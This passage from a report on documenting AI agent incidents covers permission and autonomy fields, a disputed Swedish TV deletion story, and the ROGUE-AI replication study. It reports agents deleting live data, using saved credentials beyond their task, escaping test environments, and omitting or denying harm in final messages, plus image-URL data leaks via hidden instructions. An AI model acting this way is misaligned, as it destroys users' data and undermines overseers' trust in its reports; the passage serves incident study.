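Their most useful idea is to record several facts twice, once for what the system's design allowed and once for what happened. The table applies this to the invented shared-drive deletion and adds a few details.

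| What the design allowed | What happened | Shared-drive example |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | Effective tool use | Could list, move and delete files; deleted the whole drive |
| Theoretical autonomy | Effective autonomy | Could delete without asking; did so |
| Defined arrangement of agents | Actual arrangement | Could call a second agent to search files; worked alone |

"Effective tool use" covers the tools an agent called, the arguments it passed and the responses it got, which is enough to fill in the action field. "Available tools" supplies part of the permission field. With both, a reader can see how much of its access an agent used, and so how much more damage it could have done.

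Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android phones, where research published in 2011 found that apps often request more permissions than they use. A torch app may have access to the owner's contacts but never read them. Android apps have to declare the permissions they want, so the researchers could compare that list with what each app did. An agent's owner may have no such list. Crane, for example, didn't know that the token for his web addresses could also delete his database.

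An agent's theoretical and effective autonomy can also differ. Kiro asks for approval by default but reportedly worked without intervention, and recording both values would have shown the difference.

Three more elements concern whose access the agent used. "Agent identity" records whether the agent acted as a user, with that user's permissions, or under its own identity. The "delegation chain" lists everyone who passed the task on, starting with the person or agent that began it. "Authentication tokens" are the credentials the agent used. In the PocketOS case, the chain would run from a PocketOS employee to Cursor's agent, and the token would be one that Crane had created for a different job. Comparing the two entries would show that the employee had not handed over the token with the task.

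The list of available tools would have missed the token. Pustozerova and colleagues define available tools as those accessible "by design", and nobody had designed the agent to find a credential in an unrelated file. The token would appear only after the agent had used it, and any other credentials the agent could have found but didn't would not appear at all. Searching the machine for stored keys soon after the incident would be one way to identify them.

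A public report must not contain the token, since anyone could then use it. Its type, owner and scope are enough for coding. Pustozerova and colleagues, like Ezell and colleagues, separate what a company should log from what it should disclose, but they don't say where to draw the line.

Their list has no element for reversibility or recovery. The closest element is a record of all the data an agent read and all the changes it wrote, which would help someone reconstruct the earlier state. It wouldn't show whether a backup existed elsewhere, who could reach it or whether anyone used it. They probably left recovery out because they focused on security incidents. Someone investigating a break-in mainly wants to know how the attacker got in and whether the same method would work again, while other people restore the files.

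That focus also leaves it unclear which cases belong. Pustozerova and colleagues write that an agent faithfully carrying out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user may or may not be a security incident, depending on the threats one has in mind. Grigorev let Claude Code run the command that destroyed his course platform, and no attacker was involved. A company that applied the scheme only to attacks would not record his case this way, or the many others in the registry that had no attacker. The elements don't require an attacker, so a company could use them for every serious mistake.

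### Categories or a written account

To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports use categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain a fair number of reports. They name VERIS as an example of such a scheme. "An agent at a car-rental software firm deleted three months of bookings on a Friday" identifies the firm to anyone in the industry, even without its name, while "deletion, production data, small company" could describe dozens of firms.

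A rare combination of values could identify a case even when each category is broad. Six recovery fields with four values each allow 4,096 combinations, far more than the number of records in the registry, so many cases would have a unique combination. A database can suppress combinations with too few reports, or add random noise to its published counts so that nobody can tell whether a given report is among them. Either method would erase the unusual recoveries, which are often the most instructive, such as a host restoring a backup that its customer couldn't see.

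Publishing only totals isn't completely safe either. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could use made-up reports. Suppose a database publishes a count only when a category contains at least ten reports. A company that suspects a competitor of hiding an incident could submit nine false reports in that category and see whether a count appears.

Privacy is a good reason to use broad categories when companies report in confidence, because they might otherwise report nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules, which require identifying details to be removed and protect the people who report from punishment. The argument is much weaker for a registry built from public sources. Replacing Crane's account of the deletion with "restored: yes" would protect nobody, because he had already made it public under his own name.

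Categories also make mistakes harder to correct. In the AI Incident Database's record of the Replit case, readers can still learn from the description and attached reports that the data was recovered. If the record had contained only "data loss: permanent", they could not have told from it that the value was wrong. Coders also need the original account if they later decide to separate restored data from rebuilt data, as the Claude Opus 5 case requires.

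A recovery field can be coarse and still be useful for counting. "Restored by the hosting company, within a week" would fit PocketOS without identifying it. That value shows who had the means of recovery but leaves out the exact times. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. The public record would then contain the coarse value, and an investigator could ask for the times.

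## October and November 2026: checking reports against sources and by re-running them

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. The production company Mastiff makes the show for the broadcaster TV4. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), summarised the story that morning. According to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, Mastiff had given an agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the agent had deleted everything with no way to restore it. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

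Gil (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first told Aftonbladet that what had happened was unclear, but disputed that an agent had acted independently. TV4 later investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

By then the first version had spread. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the first day, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed the agent in its headline and reported TV4's finding only in the text. The subheading of Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup, but the article still describes an AI agent wiping the season. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish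 reality TV series* (2026) corrected the story on 19 October.

A coder who had filled in a record on the first day would have to change about half of it.

| Field | After Aftonbladet's report | After TV4's finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent involved | Yes, according to unnamed sources | No, according to TV4 |
| Action | The agent deleted the finished edit | Human error at Mastiff; the exact act is unknown |
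| Permission | Access to the server, extent unknown | Not applicable |
| Authorization | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Reversibility | No means of restoring the edit | The same: the backup had failed |
| Recovery | None | None; editors are recutting the season from raw footage |
| Harm | Finished edit lost, premiere delayed to 2027 | The same |

The fields about the agent do change, but the backup failed regardless of who deleted the edit. Lindqvist said the raw material still existed, so editors can rebuild the season without restoring the old edit. The time and cost of rebuilding it are unknown, although Örn's summary mentions many hundreds of days of lost work.

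The permission field had the weakest evidence even before the correction. Tom's Hardware guessed that the agent's job might have included managing files, because the agent apparently had permission to handle them. But the only evidence for that permission was the alleged deletion.

"No agent" deserves medium confidence. TV4 investigated and spoke on the record, unlike Aftonbladet's sources, but the error happened at another company, and "the human factor" doesn't describe what anyone did. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that TV4's words don't rule out AI involvement. An employee might, for example, have given a bad instruction to a program that used AI. Priestley's paraphrase, "no AI involved", is stronger than what the other reporters quote. Amazon also blamed human error for the Kiro interruption, but it never denied that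 Kiro had deleted anything.

An editor should keep the Swedish record and mark the agent's role as contradicted, with both dates. If the record were deleted, someone could enter the story again from an old headline.

### 253 incidents checked against their sources

The Swedish story was one of two that failed a much larger check. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 reported agent incidents with more detailed sources, then rebuilt some of them to see whether newer models would make the same mistakes. Its system, ROGUE-AI, appeared in November and uses AI agents for most of the work, from searching the web to writing the tests.

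The incidents became public between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, a checking agent looked for the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's account.

| Result of the check | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 |
| Not confirmed | 7 |

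Thirty percent of the records needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Outright contradictions were rare, but the share of false stories in the news may be higher, because screening had already removed reports that didn't meet the inclusion rules.

Checking a record against a good source doesn't make it complete. ROGUE-AI's version of the Replit case ends with the loss of the production data, although Lemkin got it back. That version is enough for testing why the deletion happened, but someone who copied "data loss" from it into an incident database would repeat the old error of recording the data as lost.

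### Six labels and two model coders

Two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled each incident independently. The six labels were the setting in which the agent worked, the root cause, any adversary, the kind of harm, whether reproducing the incident would require training a model, and whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. Agreement between the models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.65 for whether the agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for the adversary.

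The label with the lowest kappa records whether an action the agent chose caused the harm, which was also the question in the cases of Mastiff's server and Amazon's Kiro. ROGUE-AI re-runs an incident only if it meets this condition and several others, and 199 of the 244 confirmed incidents did.

The two models gave different values for at least one label in 134 incidents, more than half of the collection. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, settled most of these disagreements by majority vote. In 22 places all three models gave different values, and one of the researchers chose the final value.

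Wang, Alam and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna label 72 incidents again without seeing the existing labels. The table compares the two sets of labels.

| Label | Same value | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an attacker | 66 of 72 | 92% | 0.68 | about 74% |
| Root cause | 55 of 72 | 76% | 0.70 | about 21% |

The last column shows chance agreement, calculated from the other figures using the kappa formula. It is much higher for the first label because most of the 72 incidents had no attacker.

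One researcher also read 30 incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root-cause labels on all of them. If that person could see the labels while reading, the check has the same weakness as the second review in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Even if the check was blind, finding no errors in 30 incidents is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

### Turning a report into an experiment

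ROGUE-AI treats each report as a claim about cause and effect and divides it into five elements: the task the agent was given, the environment (the system it worked in), the hazard (the part of the environment blamed in the report), the action the agent took, and the harm that followed.

| Element | Replit case, as rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Task (T) | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment (E) | A code project under a code freeze |
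| Hazard (H) | Tests that use the same database as the live site |
| Action (a*) | Running the tests |
| Harm (h) | Loss of the production records |

In the rebuilt project, the test program recreates the table of executives each time it runs. An agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, which is normally good practice, therefore wipes 1,206 production records.

The control is a second copy of the project with the same task, the same freeze and the same broken search. Its tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

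τ = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(¬H))

P(h | do(H)) is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and P(h | do(¬H)) is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of observing companies that already have it. Companies that share one database between testing and live use may also have less experienced staff or vaguer instructions, so comparing their incidents with those of other companies would mix the effects of these causes. The experiment avoids this because its two copies of the project differ only in the database.

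For example, across all the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 17.9 percent of sessions with a hazard (64 of 357) and 0.2 percent of control sessions (1 of 549), so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points. A session is one attempt at the task.

The comparison is fair only if the harm is possible in the incident version and impossible in the control. Before testing a model, ROGUE-AI runs a deliberately reckless script through both versions. The script must trigger the harm check in the incident version but not in the control. A program then compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions, and a model from another company checks that ordinary work on the task would lead an agent to the hazard.

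Each rebuild also has a "claim card" that ties every element to a sentence in the report. Builders fill gaps with neutral defaults and may not add a rule, a prohibition or a hint that the sources don't mention. ROGUE-AI's requirement that each element have support would be useful for incident records too, since Kumar and colleagues require only one quotation per record.

### Re-running the Replit deletion

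The main runs used five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol. Together they wiped the production records in about half of the Replit sessions with the shared database. The records survived in all 15 control sessions.

That result supports the explanation from Lemkin's company and Masad that the danger came from using one database for both development and live data. But the result is an average, and the models differed widely.

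| Model | Where it ran | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | ROGUE-AI's own test program | 0 of 6, then 0 of 60 in repeated runs |
| GPT-5.6-sol | ROGUE-AI's own test program | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ROGUE-AI's own test program | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0 of 3 |

Most of the harmful sessions must therefore have come from the Gemini and DeepSeek models. The agents in Codex CLI and Claude Code stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 sessions, so its true rate of harmful sessions on this test is probably below about 6 percent.

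The rebuilt agent also differs from the original in its action and its model. It runs tests, while Lemkin's Replit agent wrote that it had run a database "push", and Lemkin's agent ran on older Claude models. A coder can cite the experiment as evidence that a shared database is dangerous during a code freeze, but should leave the original command at low confidence.

### How often the harm came back

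Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, replicating some incidents several times in different settings. Each model normally ran each version three times. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of control sessions.

Three runs per condition are too few to judge one model on one incident. Suppose a model causes harm in all three sessions with the hazard and in none of the three control sessions. If the hazard had no effect, the probability that the three harmful sessions would all be ones with the hazard is 1 in 20, or 0.05. ROGUE-AI requires a p-value below 0.05 after correcting for the number of tests, so it pools results from the five models.

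By that standard, 32 replications supported the reported cause. In another 23, harm occurred too rarely to meet the standard, and two had no control. The remaining 51 produced no harm with any of the five models.

Model agents then read the transcripts of those 51 to find out why. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them without any change to the test. In another 16, the harm recurred after changes such as allowing more steps or restoring a product detail. This brought the total reproduced to 96 of 108, or 89 percent.

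For the 89 percent figure, a replication counts as reproduced if harm occurs in even one session with the hazard. Only 57 of the 108 replications (53 percent) met that test with the five main models. The rate at which an agent causes harm is lower, at 18 to 33 percent. None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will cause harm on an ordinary working day, because these sessions all contained a hazard from a known incident.

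The well-known cases of 2026 often did not recur when re-run. GPT-5.6-luna never made Lobstar Wilde's mistaken payment in 60 repeated sessions, though the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did. Neither GPT-5.6-sol nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 destroyed the rebuilt DataTalks.Club platform in three sessions each. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five main models on the same 63.

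Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. Records therefore need to describe the databases, accounts and instructions around an agent as well as name its model. The model can still matter a great deal in a single case, as it did in the Replit test.

### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents eligible for testing, 72 caused harm outside a laboratory or a company's own tests. Sixty-two of these had no attacker. The most common kind of harm was data loss, with 32 incidents, followed by disclosure of data and breaches of containment, with 10 each. (A breach of containment means that an agent got out of the environment meant to confine it.)

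Attacks look much more common in the full collection because it includes 89 that researchers demonstrated on real products. Of those, 76 relied on instructions hidden in text the agent read, compared with only two of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference between demonstrations and actual harm.

"Data loss" in these 32 incidents may include data that was later recovered, because the scheme records the kind of harm but not whether anyone got the data back. The Replit deletion, the OpenClaw emails and the DataTalks.Club database could all fit the label, though the outcomes for their owners were very different.

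### What agents wrote after causing harm

Agents left the harm out of their last message, or denied it, in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57 percent) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37 percent). A coder who relied on those messages would have missed a large share of the harmful events that the experimenters could see.

The figures combine omissions with denials, and many of the omissions may not be deceptive. In the Replit rebuild, an agent could repair the search, see the tests pass and truthfully report both without noticing that the live records were gone. GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent saw output that revealed the hazard but did not name the hazard in its own text before acting.

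Agents also overstate harm. The original Replit agent called a recoverable deletion permanent, and Gemini CLI reported losing files that it had only moved. ROGUE-AI's counts cover silence and denial about real harm, so they don't show how often agents report a loss that never happened.

For these reasons, ROGUE-AI ignores the agent's account and uses ordinary code to inspect the environment after each session.

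| Action | What the code inspects | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Files, database rows and saved versions of code | Something that should be there is missing |
| Payment | The ledger | A transfer or purchase beyond the task |
| Message | Sent mail | Mail that broke the user's rule |
| Disclosure | The network log | Private data reached an outside address |

The network log can reveal leaks that leave the original files unchanged, as with EchoLeak. Investigators of real incidents could use similar evidence, such as a row count, a wallet's public history or a mailbox's sent folder.

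But the end state alone doesn't show who acted. Mastiff's server would have looked just as empty whether an employee or an agent had deleted the season. ROGUE-AI can attribute a change because it controls the environment, so what else was running there is known. In a real company, a coder also needs the activity log or the account history.

Even in the experiments, the end state can reflect something other than the agent's choice. In two replications, a malicious mail server secretly copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. The code correctly detected the leak, but the agent had only sent an email with a tool the user had installed.

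### Details that reports leave out

Trying to reproduce an incident shows which facts are missing from its report. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that reports rarely include the model and its version, the system prompt, the software that runs the agent, the earlier conversation, or the tool output the agent saw just before it acted. Eleven of the 51 replications that failed at first needed a product detail that the report had left out.

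In several attacks, for instance, the missing detail was that the product automatically displayed images in the agent's reply. An attacker could hide private data in an image's web address, and loading the image would send the data out. The same reply in a plain text window would leak nothing. After the builders restored such details, eight of the 11 reproduced.

An incident record should therefore have separate entries for the agent's output and the product's response to it, because a single entry such as "The agent leaked data" doesn't distinguish between them.

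Seven of the 12 replications that never reproduced the reported behavior involved deletions or cloud systems, including versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club cases. Their reports give the harmful command but little of what came before it. In the DataTalks.Club case, a single swapped file determined what the command would destroy. An agent that starts from a different conversation may have no reason to take the same step.

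### Permission and reversibility

ROGUE-AI can test the effect of access even though its labels don't record access. In September 2026 the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In ROGUE-AI's reconstruction of the case, the browser held a saved sign-in. The five models used the sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and none entered that area in 30 control sessions. This is good evidence that agents use credentials they can access, even when nobody has offered them for the task.

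A researcher still couldn't search ROGUE-AI's catalogue for every incident in which the agent found a credential or had a login that allowed deletion. The nearest label is the root cause "unchecked authority", meaning the agent took a high-impact action "without the confirmation, limit or scoping a human process would require". It covers 27 of the 199 incidents, and 21 of the 72 with real-world harm.

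To apply it, a coder has to decide what the agent could do, whether the action was serious, and what safeguards a sensible organisation would have had. Only the first is a fact about permission, so two coders who agree on what a login allowed could still disagree about whether a person should have had to confirm its use.

The label also applies only when no other cause fits. ROGUE-AI classifies the DataTalks.Club deletion as "wrong target", and its example of "instruction disregard" is breaking a code freeze, as happened in the Replit case. Both agents had enough access to delete live data, but neither label records that. The number of incidents involving agents with too much access could therefore be considerably higher than 21.

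No label records whether the harm could be undone. The harm check runs when the session ends and counts missing rows as harm whether or not a backup exists. The builders could add a backup to a replication and test whether someone can restore it, but this would only show that their own backup worked. Re-running the agent would not have revealed whether Railway had a copy of PocketOS's data, because that depended on Railway's systems.

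The method is even less able to test recovery, which depends on what people did afterwards. The checking stage is more useful here than the experiments, because an agent that already reads a company's postmortem to correct a date could also record whether the data was recovered, who restored it and how long that took.

### How far a replication supports the original report

An experiment that reproduces the harm shows that the hazard can cause it in the models tested, but doesn't prove that the hazard caused the original event. The original agent may have used another model, received different instructions or reached the same result in a different way, as the Replit rebuild probably did.

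A failed replication is also weak evidence against a report. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 sessions of the Kiro test, but this doesn't support Amazon's account over the newspaper's. Nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineers told Kiro or what it saw before the interruption, so ROGUE-AI had to fill those gaps with defaults.

The simulated settings are another limit. Most replications ran in one test program with invented data, and only ten also ran in Codex CLI and Claude Code. Results there were similar for the same models, but all ten concerned destructive actions, so they are weak evidence about payments or email. Some events were too large to rebuild in full. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ROGUE-AI reproduced the agents' first requests for help on a shared message board,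 but not their escape from the test environment.

Models might also behave differently because the incidents were described in their training data. When shown the opening of each replication, three models correctly named the incident for 12 of the 108, and harm was about as common in those 12 as in the rest. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the overall results, though a model could still be influenced by an incident it doesn't name.

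When models serve as coders and builders, models from different companies may misunderstand a report in the same way, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. If a test rebuilds the wrong event because of that misunderstanding, code that counts missing rows can't correct the mistake.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the builders by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. As the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at similar rates in both sets, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old ones. But in five of the 11 cases, the incident recurred in one version and not the other. ROGUE-AI's overall harm rates are therefore safer to cite than its result for a single incident, unless a second team has rebuilt that incident and got the same result.
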